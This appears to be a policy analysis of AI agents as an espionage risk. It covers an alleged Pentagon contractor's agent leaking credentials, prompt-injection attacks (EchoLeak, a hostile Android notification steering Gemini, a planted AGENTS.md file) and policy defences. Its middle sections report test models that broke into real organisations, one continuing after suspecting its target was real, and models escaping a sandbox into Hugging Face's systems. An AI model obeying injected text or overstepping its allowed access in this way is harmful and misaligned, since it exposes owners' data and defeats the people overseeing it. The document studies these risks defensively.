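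There is also a precedent from 2018, when the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) adds that officials attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security. The stolen data included material on Sea Dragon, a project to develop a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). The contractor had kept all the data on an unclassified network. Unnamed officials said that, taken together, it could count as classified (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese Hackers Raid US Contractor for Submarine Tech*).

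Aggregation is a well-founded worry in general, but in the Accenture case the sources described the agent sending out credentials and a map, not documents. For aggregation to matter there, someone would have had to obtain the credentials, log in while they still worked and copy many files. There is no public record of anyone taking any of those steps.

### Code that moves to a classified network

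An intruder with the leaked login could also tamper with software. Developers test some tools on NIPRNet before the Pentagon installs them on isolated networks that handle secret material. The intruder could add a back door to a tool during testing, and if reviewers missed it, the Pentagon would install the compromised tool on an isolated network.

According to ifeng, Williams told WIRED that the government's usual scanning might not catch a deliberate back door. The scanners look for programming mistakes that leave software open to attack, and a back door that works as its author intended need not contain one. Agents also write code much faster than people do, which puts more pressure on reviewers.

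This route could do more damage than stolen documents, but it is much less likely. The intruder has to get the credentials, use them before anyone changes them, alter a tool, get the change past review and have picked a tool that somebody later moves. If each of the five steps had an even chance of success, the plan would work about 3 per cent of the time. Those odds are made up, and a good intelligence service would improve some of them, but plans that depend on this many steps usually fail.

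An air gap also limits code that has already crossed it. The back door can't send files out over the internet, so a spy would need another way to retrieve them. A saboteur wouldn't have that problem, because his code could delete data or stop working on a chosen date.

The agent reportedly spent two months saving its own code into the system with administrative rights. Even if no outsider ever logged in, somebody should check all of that code before any of it moves to a classified network, a precaution that would take little effort. WIRED did not report that any tampered code had reached such a network, and nobody has said publicly whether the code has been checked.

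### The map, and Anthropic's servers

The map may stay useful longer than the passwords. Matt Triner, founder of the Washington IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, said attackers use a network map to identify the important machines and learn how they connect. An administrator can change a password in a minute, but rearranging a network takes far longer, so the map could still be mostly right a year later.

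The accounts of WIRED's report hardly discuss another possible leak. Claude Code, like Kimi Claw, uses a model that runs remotely, so any files the agent read would have gone to Anthropic's servers. If those files included CUI, it left the Pentagon's control even if the third-party website received nothing.

Sending these files to Anthropic, an American company, is less worrying than sending them to Moonshot, but it would still raise the objection that led the House to block Copilot. Where it applies, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard Pentagon contract clause, requires contractors to ensure that an outside cloud service handling protected data meets a government security standard and cooperates in investigations. An employee's personal account probably could not meet those requirements.

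### Why the login didn't stop it

A login check can't establish who is at the keyboard once the user has handed the credentials to a program. The system registered the contractor as working, and the logs would presumably have recorded the agent's actions under the contractor's name.

The available accounts don't explain how the agent got around the normal login controls, so it's unclear which of them failed. Some general precautions would have made the arrangement harder or less dangerous:

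- a check that needs the person to be present, such as a physical card, at the start of every session;
- credentials that expire after a few hours, so that a leaked copy soon becomes useless;
- separate accounts for programs, with permission to do one job;
- administrative rights that a person has to request each time and that lapse afterwards.

The last two would probably have helped most, because they limit the damage even when an employee breaks the rules. They follow the same principle as David C's advice to assume that someone will trick an agent. An agent that could edit one project but not start servers or see the wider network could have leaked much less.

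Monitoring might also have caught it sooner. If the contractor's account was saving code at four in the morning, or a hundred times an hour, which a person is unlikely to do, a simple alert could have prompted someone to call and ask about it.

### Why outgoing traffic didn't raise an alarm

The agent would have made at least two kinds of outside connection: a steady exchange with its model and the reported transmission to the third-party website.

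The first should have been fairly easy to spot, since the addresses of Anthropic's servers are not secret. The Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026, as 商傳媒 notes, and flagging traffic to those servers would then have been an obvious measure. But the sources date the incident only to earlier in the year, so the agent may have run before the ban.

The website was a harder case because web traffic is normally encrypted, so a monitor may see where a request goes but not the password inside it. Programmers also fetch tools and documentation from all over the internet, so one more connection looks ordinary. NIST's warning should have helped, but only if someone had used it to set up a block. A list of approved sites would have been stricter, because the agent could not have reached any others. But programmers would be annoyed at having to request each new site, and EchoLeak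 showed that such lists can be bypassed.

A ban on a supplier, such as the one on Claude, mainly stops organisations from buying the product. It is poorly suited to stopping a contractor with a personal subscription, who never goes through the purchasing office. Before the ban was formally adopted, Anthropic argued that it could apply only to the use of Claude in work on the department's contracts, not to a contractor's other work. Even on that narrow reading, the ban would cover someone using Claude on a Pentagon system. A federal appeals court has since rejected Anthropic's challenge, and on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear it.

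### Did Accenture have to report it?

According to WIRED's sources, Accenture's staff did not at first treat the incident as serious or urgent, and the company did not initially report it to the government. WIRED, citing a June 2026 document, wrote that contractors must report a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

That document is only a proposed rule, as Mayer Brown explains. It would extend to civilian agencies' contractors a duty that defence contractors already have under the Pentagon clause on protected data. That clause also gives contractors 72 hours from discovery to report, so the two months in which nobody noticed the agent would not in themselves breach the clause.

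It's less certain that the clause applied. It covers unclassified systems owned by a contractor, or operated by or for one, if they handle protected defence information. If Accenture ran the system for the Pentagon, it probably had to report. If the Pentagon ran the system and Accenture only supplied staff, the company could argue that the clause did not cover the incident, though other parts of its contract might. 商傳媒 notes that nobody has publicly established whether the clause applied or whether Accenture broke it. So Accenture could have met its obligations, as it says it did, even if the sources are right about the agent.

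If the clause did apply, lack of proof that anyone stole data would be a poor reason not to report the incident, because the clause defines a compromise to include a breach of a system's security policy in which unauthorised disclosure "may have occurred". Giving an administrator's login to an unapproved agent that then sent it to a website seems to fit that definition. Triner told WIRED that an incident like the one described was "absolutely one that would need to be reported".

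The proposed rule would be narrower. An earlier draft, from January 2025, gave contractors only eight hours to report and covered suspected incidents. The new version drops suspected incidents and excludes mishandled CUI if there was no actual disclosure, damage or unauthorised access. That should spare the government many pointless reports, but it would also give a company in Accenture's position more room to decide that it had nothing to report. Lawyers could dispute whether access by an agent with a valid login counts as unauthorised.

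The Pentagon also needs prompt reports because it can cancel a stolen login only if it knows about the theft. The existing clause requires a contractor that discovers an incident to preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting it. If nobody treats the event as an incident, the logs that could show whether a spy used the login may be gone before anyone looks for them.

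### Why someone would do this

Nothing in the report suggests that the contractor meant any harm. According to the sources, the contractor wanted a program to do some tedious work, which would make them a careless insider rather than a malicious one.

According to Triner, the government wants contractors to deliver faster and more cheaply, and an agent that writes code all night helps with both. But a contractor that admits to a security incident may lose business. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the Defense Department. A company with contracts that large has reason to hope that an incident is minor, as does the employee who caused it.

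A separate case, with no known link to this one, shows that the fear is realistic. According to *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the FBI removed the contractor in early October after the breach, which may have exposed sensitive information about its employees. The FBI was entitled to remove someone who had left a known vulnerability unpatched. But if people expect the same punishment whether they admit a mistake early or are caught later, some will keep quiet.

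Habit probably also plays a part. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* argues that people who upload files and paste text into an AI system every day stop thinking of it as risky. It cites research that found users often disclose more personal information to conversational agents than to other people or questionnaires, though this is only indirect evidence about passwords. Still, a programmer who uses Claude Code at home every evening may see connecting it at work as a small step.

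It is unclear from public accounts whether the contractor had an approved coding agent. If not, a better official tool might have prevented the episode, as better phones might have at the Secret Service. If the contractor had one but preferred their own, the Pentagon would need tighter technical limits.

### Since the report

The Pentagon does not seem to have announced an inquiry or a new rule in response to the case. Its most relevant recent decision, on 13 July, came before WIRED's story and loosened the rules for contractors. It suspended a requirement, due to start on 10 November 2026, for many defence contractors to have an outside assessor certify that they protect CUI properly, and ordered a 60-day review of the programme. It argued that the cost and a shortage of assessors were driving small companies away from defence work. Contractors still have to assess themselves against 110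 security controls, and false answers can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit by the government.

An outside assessor probably would not have found this agent, because assessors visit only occasionally and check whether a company has sensible controls on its own systems. The agent reportedly ran on the Pentagon's network, where the department's own staff had two months to notice it.

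## Are agents a new kind of intelligence risk?

A careless person with the contractor's login could have leaked it without an agent. If agents only speed up mistakes people already make, security services can mostly keep their existing rules for passwords, permissions and private phones. They need new rules if an agent lets an outsider do things he couldn't do with a fitness app, a stolen account or a bribed clerk.

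### The six cases side by side

Information can leak through an agent in four ways: the owner shares too much, the operator or its government takes the data, an outsider redirects the agent, or the agent oversteps on its own. People also overshare with ordinary apps, and app operators also misuse data, so older cases involving apps fit in the same table.

| Case | What leaked or could leak | Route | Who had to err | Could an outsider choose what to take? | Documented harm |
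|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness and location apps | Positions of bases, ships and bodyguards | Owner overshares; companies sell the data | The owner, often unknowingly | Only from what people posted or apps collected | Many exposures; no death proved |
| Messaging apps | A strike plan; officials' chats | Owner overshares or falls for a trick | The official | Yes, within a stolen account | Thousands of stolen accounts |
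| TikTok, Copilot, DeepSeek, Kimi Claw | What users type; with Kimi Claw, also mail and files | Operator has access | The owner who uses or connects it | With Kimi Claw, the operator could | ByteDance staff looked up journalists' data; no proof that Chinese intelligence received any |
| EchoLeak | Whatever Copilot had fetched to answer a question | Outsider redirects the agent | Microsoft | Partly | No known victim |
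| OpenClaw | Files, passwords and messages | Outsider redirects or takes over the agent | The owner or the developers | Yes, almost anything the owner could open | Malicious skills and fake installers; no known loss from a state office |
| Contractor's agent | A login and a network map | Owner overshares; agent may have overstepped | The contractor | Nothing suggests that anyone did | Alleged by unnamed sources; Accenture denies it |

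In five of the six cases, the person holding the device could have prevented at least part of the leak. EchoLeak was the exception, because even a careful employee with a careful employer was exposed.

An attacker who controls OpenClaw can ask for every document about a particular negotiation, while somebody who studies Strava gets only what runners happened to post. But the harm from the older technology is better documented. For agents, the evidence consists of criminals' malware, researchers' demonstrations and one disputed news story. That is partly because agents are new. Muse, for example, had been on sale for only three months by December 2026.

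### Three views of the problem

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents only amplify existing risks, through the access they inherit. Several of the cases support this. The trade ministry adviser should not have copied official trips into a private calendar, and the contractor's login probably allowed more than the job needed. A folder open to 4,000 employees is badly protected whether an agent or an intern opens it. Employers also know how to remove unnecessary permissions, and doing so protects them against thieves and disgruntled staff too.

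But good permissions can't solve the whole problem, because a spy often wants exactly what the owner is allowed to see, such as the adviser's negotiating brief. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot kept to each employee's permissions. Inherited access explains how much an agent can leak, but not why a stranger's email would make it leak anything.

A second view is that employers should treat agents as they treat staff who might betray them. Rowe (2026), in *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*, reports that Google DeepMind published a security framework in June 2026 that calls agents "potential insider threats". Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion because agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Defences at the edge of a network are designed to detect intruders, so they aren't suited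 to catching an agent with a valid login. Employers therefore have to limit what each agent can reach, record what it does and be able to suspend it, as they do with staff.

The comparison with staff has limits. Vetting officers look for debts, grudges and foreign relatives, and an agent has none of these. An agent with a good record can also start following an attacker's instructions halfway through a task because of something it has just read, then go back to working normally for its owner. And while deceiving a clerk compromises only that clerk, millions of people may be using the same model with the same weakness.

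The third view is that agents pose a new kind of risk because a stranger can give them orders in plain language. The best support for this view is David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable". Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), written for American state and local governments, calls prompt injection a likely growing threat to them. Stealing from someone's computer used to require malicious code, a password or a person to deceive, but with an agent, a well-chosen paragraph may be enough.

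Agents can add to the risk from phishing, which also uses plain language and has worked well on people for decades. An agent may read every message that arrives, at any hour and in any major language. People usually fall for phishing emails only during waking hours, and some will mention an odd request to a colleague. A hijacked agent can also carry out the later steps of an attack itself, whereas a person who falls for a phishing email tends to do one thing, such as typing in a password, and the attacker must do the rest.

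These views are compatible, although their proponents tend to present them as rivals. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) combines them for programmers' agents, which have their users' privileges, load untrusted content and can act with little human review. An agent's access determines how much can be lost, and how easily its model can be confused determines who can cause the loss. Treating the agent as an insider is a way to watch for that loss.

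### Searching and sorting

Agents may also pose a new kind of risk because of what they let a spy do, most obviously active search. A hijacked agent can look for the information an attacker wants, whereas a fitness app leaks only what its users record.

In a statement carried by SecurityBrief US, Google's threat analysts described a similar change in hackers' own tools, "from passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". An infostealer is malware that steals the kinds of passwords and files its author specified. The analysts were describing AI tools that attackers run themselves, so their statement doesn't show that anyone is harvesting data through victims' personal agents.

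Active search distinguishes agents from Strava, but ordinary espionage already involves it. A Russian hacker who has taken over a Signal account can scroll through it, and a bribed clerk can look for a particular file. An agent's search may also cover only part of what the owner can open, as in EchoLeak.

Sorting the material before it leaves the device is a better candidate for a new kind of risk. The hackers who stole the Sea Dragon files took 614 gigabytes. A forty-page brief in plain text takes up about 120 kilobytes, roughly a five-millionth of that. An unexplained transfer the size of the Sea Dragon theft might well set off an alarm, but nobody would notice the brief among an official's ordinary mail. Thieves used to have to take a lot because their software couldn't tell which documents were important, and then somebody who knew the language and the subject had to read it all. An agent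 can do the first reading on the victim's side, using computing that the victim pays for.

Agents could also make aggregation easier. An agent with access to a calendar, a travel folder and a mailbox could combine their contents to work out key information, such as which two officials will be in which hotel on Thursday. Quist's adversary may not have to compile this himself if he hijacks the agent.

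Intelligence services collect in bulk because they often don't know in advance what will matter. A routine spare-parts order may be valuable to an analyst who has seen ten others. An agent that sends only what looks important will miss that order, so the attacker gives up completeness in return for stealth.

### Acting as the owner

An agent can also act in its owner's name. The Hacker News describes how Or Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, got Google's Gemini assistant on Android to treat a hostile notification as useful context. In his tests, Gemini faked a message from the victim's boss, made the phone join a Zoom call, opened internet-connected windows in the victim's home and altered its own long-term memory. The attack didn't require a malicious app on the phone. Google had strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach demonstrated an earlier attack using calendar invitations, but Yair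 got around the new defences. Google has since fixed this too, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique outside a test.

Forgers impersonated people long before agents existed, and anyone who steals a Signal account can write to the victim's colleagues. An agent impersonates its owner more convincingly because it can imitate years of their mail and refer to their last conversation with the recipient. Colleagues may also get used to slightly stiff messages from each other's agents, so a strange one would not stand out.

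People who write to an agent's owner are also exposed, and they never agreed to it. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "contextual integrity" for the idea that information should stay within the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A colleague may tell the adviser about an illness so that she can cover a meeting, but not want anyone else to know. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that move personal data between private and professional settings.

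Spies have long read one person's letters to learn about another, and one careless member can already expose a whole group chat. Agents are different because their owners keep work and private life in separate accounts but then connect both to the same program. An outsider who gets in through a school newsletter sent to the private account could obtain the defence attaché's phone number from the work account.

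### Cheap attacks that look normal

Attacks with AI can be quick and cheap. Earlier in 2026, hackers used agents to break into a cloud service and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The hackers used their own agents, but an intelligence service that hijacked other people's agents would also save labour.

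Sending a malicious email costs almost nothing, as with phishing, but finding text that works is expensive, so targeting a particular person can still cost a lot. As an invented example, suppose a foreign service spends $200,000 developing a message that hijacks about five of a ministry's 500 agents, or about $40,000 per agent. The service can't choose which five, and they may belong to staff with no access to sensitive information. If it needs one particular official, it could spend the whole $200,000 and get nothing.

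A hijacked agent's traces look like normal use, as logins with stolen passwords always have, so this last claimed novelty is not new. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) warns that attackers hijack service accounts and other machine credentials that "blend into normal business operations". ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.)

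Agents make it harder to spot an intruder by behaviour. The FBI lists signs of an attack run by AI, such as very fast decisions and quick rewording of failed requests. A legitimate agent also works fast and retries when something fails, so in an office where half the staff use agents, those signs would flag all of these users as possible intruders.

On the other hand, a prompt injection leaves a written copy of the attacker's instructions. The adviser's invitation, including the hidden passage, is still in her mailbox unless the agent deleted it. An investigator who thinks to look there can read what the attacker asked for. Spyware and private conversations usually leave less evidence.

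None of these abilities is new to espionage, except perhaps sorting through material on the victim's side with little effort. A spy with a stolen login can also search a mailbox, write as its owner and read what her friends have told her, but he needs an analyst who knows the language and has the time. A hijacked agent already has the victim's access and can do the analyst's work, and a stranger can start the whole process with one message. That combination is new enough to need its own defences.

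### Agents that overstepped in tests

An agent can also cause a break-in when no outsider is involved. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had compromised three organisations. The models were told to break into simulated targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

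Anthropic regards these incidents mainly as a failure of the test environment. That is partly fair, since the models were following instructions in what they took to be an exercise. But one model continued after its written reasoning suggested that the target might be real, while another stopped when it concluded that its target was unrelated to the test. According to eWeek, OpenAI's models went further, using a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

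An agent asked to sort invitations has no instruction to hack anything, so these tests are weak evidence of how often a personal agent would do harm by itself. But they do support treating agents as insiders. A filter against strangers' messages would have made no difference, because no outsider was involved. Limiting where the agents could connect and having someone monitor what they did might have helped.

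### Spyware and human sources

A foreign intelligence service could buy spyware for an official's phone or recruit somebody in the official's office instead of hijacking the official's AI agent.

| | Hijacked agent | Commercial phone spyware | Recruited human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per message, but more to find text that works | Often tens of thousands of dollars per phone, or more | Months or years of an officer's time, plus any payments |
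| Access | Accounts and files the owner has connected | Nearly everything on the phone, often with microphone and camera | Whatever the person can see or hear, including on isolated networks |
| Reliability | Uneven; the agent may refuse, pick the wrong file or misreport | High while the phone has the right flaw | Can judge what matters, but may lie or lose their nerve |
| Persistence | One task, or longer if the order gets into the agent's memory | Until an update, a restart or discovery | Sometimes decades |
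| Risk of exposure | The message may survive, but there is nobody to arrest | Specialists can find traces on the phone | Prison for the source and expulsion for the officer |

The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, charged $650,000 to spy on ten phones, plus $500,000 for installation. That is $115,000 a phone for the first ten, though prices will have changed since. A spyware buyer gets access to the phones it chooses, whereas the invented campaign above caught five officials at random for $40,000 each. A well-funded intelligence service would probably still pay for spyware to reach a defence minister's phone. Injection makes more sense against a few hundred middle-ranking officials, none of whom would justify spending $115,000.

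Spyware also gives broader access than an agent. It can usually read messages in any app on the phone and switch on the microphone, while an agent connected only to a calendar can reveal only the calendar. But an agent in the cloud may hold ten years of mail that the owner never downloaded to the phone. An attacker could also combine the two methods by using spyware on a phone to read the memory of the owner's personal agent.

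A human source is slow and expensive to recruit. Moscow paid Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, about $2.5 million over the nine years before his arrest in 1994. In return it learned the names of people spying for the United States, several of whom were executed. An AI agent on a private phone should not have access to such names. A person can also carry a document out of a room with no network connection, report what the boss fears, and notice that nobody believes in the official plan.

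An outsider who relies on software gives up that judgement. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that makes tools for offensive hacking, says automated attacks are very fast "but you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. Lin was talking about AI tools that break into networks. A hijacked agent already has a login and can be much stealthier than those tools, but his remark about depth probably applies. The agent does one task, and the outsider can't easily ask it to assess the result.

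Recruiters might find AI agents most useful for choosing people to approach. A mailbox can reveal debts, an affair, a sick child or a missed promotion, and searching hundreds of mailboxes for such things used to take many people. A failed prompt injection also does the service far less harm than a failed pitch, after which the target may report the officer to the police.

### States already attack with agents

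Governments use their own agents to break into other people's systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers told the model that it was testing defences for a security company. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and it got into a small number of the targets. It sometimes reported logins that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

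A year later, US officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches, including of systems that the CIA and FBI use. They think the same hackers probably also got into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. The hackers used Artex, a program that a Chinese engineer had released as a defensive tool in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin, Artex uses AI agents to automate steps that once needed a person, and typically tries many known flaws that the target hasn't repaired. It relies on outside AI models rather than its own.

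It is unclear how much the hackers took, and the attribution comes from officials and experts, some of them unnamed. Beijing usually denies such allegations, but its embassy in Washington had not responded when Reuters asked about this one, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

The FBI's notice of 5 December describes campaigns since at least October against governments, police forces and others around the world, but names no state. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI gave no number of incidents, and people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. The American cyber agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

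Withdrawing Artex seems to have achieved little. Its developer took the code down in October, but a search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control pages, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

All of these hackers used their own agents, and they could have attacked a ministry just as easily if it had banned personal agents from every phone and laptop. The breaches are therefore evidence of what states can do with AI, not of the danger officials create by using it.

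### No confirmed hijacking of an official's agent

There is no confirmed public case of a state hijacking an official's own AI agent. Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient hacking groups that often work for governments. By March the Center for Internet Security had written that attackers were already testing prompt injection to steal sensitive information, but it did not say that any of them worked for a state. The FBI warned in its December notice that hidden prompts in emails, invoices or customer requests can misdirect an organisation's internal AI tools, but it described no such incident.

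In the nearest case, Google reported in November that a group it links to North Korea had altered the settings of Claude Code at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes how the hackers posed as recruiters, lured employees to a fake meeting page and persuaded them to run a supposed diagnostic program. Once inside, they changed a settings file stored with the company's code. When a programmer opened that code in Claude Code, the agent downloaded a back door.

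Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* reports that Google called the tactic an evolution in how North Korea weaponises AI. The case shows a state-linked group turning victims' own agents against them. But the victims were companies with cryptocurrency to steal, and the hackers were already inside their systems when they reached the agent. They also changed the agent's configuration, which is closer to tampering with a program than to tricking a model with a message.

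Another incident looks more like a real prompt injection, though nobody knows who was behind it. In October, Forever Security found a file in a customer's downloads folder containing instructions for AI coding agents to install known malware. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file got there (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). In the company's tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents.

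The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that states aren't doing this. Researchers first caught Pegasus on a phone in 2016, years after NSO had begun selling it. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that a state had or had not hijacked an official's agent by now, and that if one had, there was a 15 per cent chance of the public knowing. The silence should then lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 46:

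0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The 15 per cent is a guess. If hijackings were common, somebody would probably have found one, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a few careful operations.

There are also more officials to target each year. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of American states and territories, 82 per cent said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The figures don't show what share of employees used it, and most of those who did were probably using chatbots rather than agents.

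States may not need to hijack agents yet. In the autumn of 2026, hackers linked to China approached American policy researchers while posing as former US officials and an Anthropic employee, then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*). While an email impersonating someone well known still gets people to hand over a whole account, a spy has little reason to spend months finding text that will hijack an agent.

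## What rules security services can set for agents

No one has yet confirmed a hijacking of an official's agent, so security services have to base their rules on general advice. The fullest advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with America's CISA and NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. Its bluntest recommendation is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

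They wrote it for organisations that build, buy or run agents, and they don't discuss agents that employees set up on private phones. On 6 November, three Singaporean agencies released advice for private users, the *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (CSA, 2026). *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) reports that the advisory recommends asking an employer before connecting a work account, so employers need to decide whether to allow it.

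All of this is advice. Even the measures Singapore published in June for organisations running agents are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026). An employer who wants staff to follow them has to make them workplace rules.

### Banning products by name

A ban on a named program is quick to write and easy to obey, and it gives a security officer clear grounds to delete that program from an office computer.

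A list of named agents also goes out of date quickly. A ministry that drew one up in August 2026 would have missed Muse and dots, which came out the following month. By November the Singaporean agencies' examples of personal agents also included Hermes and Grok Bot, according to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026). When Chinese state employers restricted OpenClaw, many users there moved to domestic versions of it.

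A ban on a named product can also be challenged in court. The Pentagon had planned to offer Anthropic's Claude to its staff, but the two sides fell out over contract terms, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that a federal district judge called the department's actions "illegal and baseless" in August, but that a federal appeals court has rejected a challenge by the company. Meanwhile, staff had no official access to Claude, which at least one contractor reportedly wanted enough to connect a personal account.

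An employer can ban a function rather than named products, as the Pentagon did with location features in 2018. For example, it could forbid staff to connect any unapproved program that can read work messages and act on them. This rule would cover products released later, but staff would have to work out whether a new feature in their mail app counts.

### Leaving phones outside the room

Governments already keep private phones out of rooms where people discuss secrets, usually by making staff leave them in a locker by the door. This stops a hijacked agent or spyware from listening to a meeting through the phone's microphone, and nobody has to know what is on the phone.

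But Muse and dots run on their makers' computers, so they keep working while the phone is in the locker. If the trade ministry adviser's agent can read her private mailbox, it can do so while she is in the secure room. It can also read whatever she types about the meeting afterwards.

The drawback is that a school or a sick parent can't reach staff directly. That is acceptable for a few rooms and a few hours. If a ministry extended the rule to a whole building, staff would probably spend much of the day going outside to check messages.

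### Allowing agents only on managed devices

On a managed device, the employer can decide which agents run, much as the Air Force turned off advertising IDs on its phones. The employer can also install updates and wipe the device if it is stolen.

Controlling the device isn't enough for agents that run in the cloud, because someone could connect a work mailbox to Muse from any web browser. The ministry therefore also has to block outside programs from connecting to work accounts, which administrators can do in the large office mail services. It should also allow work mail to be opened only on managed devices, because the mail server can't distinguish an agent using the browser on a private laptop from the laptop's owner.

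Together these settings would keep personal agents out of a work mailbox without anyone inspecting a private phone. Of the measures here, they probably give the most protection for the effort and expense. They don't stop an official from copying the details of a trip into a private calendar or photographing a screen. They also require the employer to supply phones that work, because otherwise staff use their own, as the Secret Service's experience shows.

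### Offering an approved agent: GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has built the largest official substitute for private AI tools. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models, to troops, civilian staff and contractors. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. According to Vincent, all three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data.

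A senior official said that by late September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. Another official gave a higher figure the same week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two officials can't have been counting in the same way, since one week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. On either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried it.

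Staff can also build agents on the platform. They had built 100,000 by April, according to Harper. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* gives a total of more than half a million, including over 40,000 in the first week. Google, which supplies the tool and has reason to favor a high count, sponsored that page. Neither count shows how many agents are still in use or what they can access, and some may only do simple tasks such as helping with travel forms.

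A deployment of half a million agents is much larger than the British advice to "start small", reprinted in New Business, would suggest. Someone has to check what all those agents can open. To use an invented rate, if one in a thousand had far too much access, that would be 500 agents.

GenAI.mil keeps work on systems that the Pentagon can monitor, under contracts it can enforce. This is much safer than having half a million people paste drafts into private accounts. But it also gives a foreign intelligence service a single platform to study, and a flaw like EchoLeak could expose many military commands until someone fixed it.

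The department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well. Because those networks are air-gapped, a disloyal employee is a bigger worry there than an outsider's email. An employee with wide access may never have found the most damaging files among millions, but an assistant could find them in a minute. The department would need to tighten permissions on old folders before connecting an agent to them.

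An approved agent also needs a lot of computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "We don't have the capacity", according to Harper.

The usage figures don't show that anyone gave up a private agent. A soldier may use an official assistant to write a supply request, but he will want something else to book a family holiday. A good official assistant reduces how much work he does on private tools, but he still has his private agent, which keeps whatever he has told it.

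### Limiting permissions and asking for approval

Singapore is building a stricter system for its public officers. The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* describes tools that could forbid agents from deleting files or emailing anyone outside the government. These limits stay the same when the government replaces one company's AI with another's.

A ban on outside email would have stopped the adviser's agent from sending her itinerary to the fake conference, but it would also stop the agent from answering real ones. The next best rule is to require human approval for outside email. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells organisations to "Require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions", and gives external messages as an example.

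Limits on an agent have to be set outside the conversation with it. The November advisory warns users, "Do not rely solely on chat instructions to limit your agent's actions". A model may ignore or lose track of such an instruction. Lee reports that users should therefore set the limit in the app's settings and in those of the services it connects to. ASD and its partners add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval.

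If an agent asked its owner for approval 40 times a day, and she needed 30 seconds to read each request properly, she would spend 20 minutes a day on approvals, or 75 hours over a working year of 225 days. Few people would keep that up. If the agent had to ask only before writing to a new outside address, perhaps four times a day, she would spend two minutes a day. The reply to the conference would be among those four requests, and she would have a reasonable chance of noticing her colleagues' names in it.

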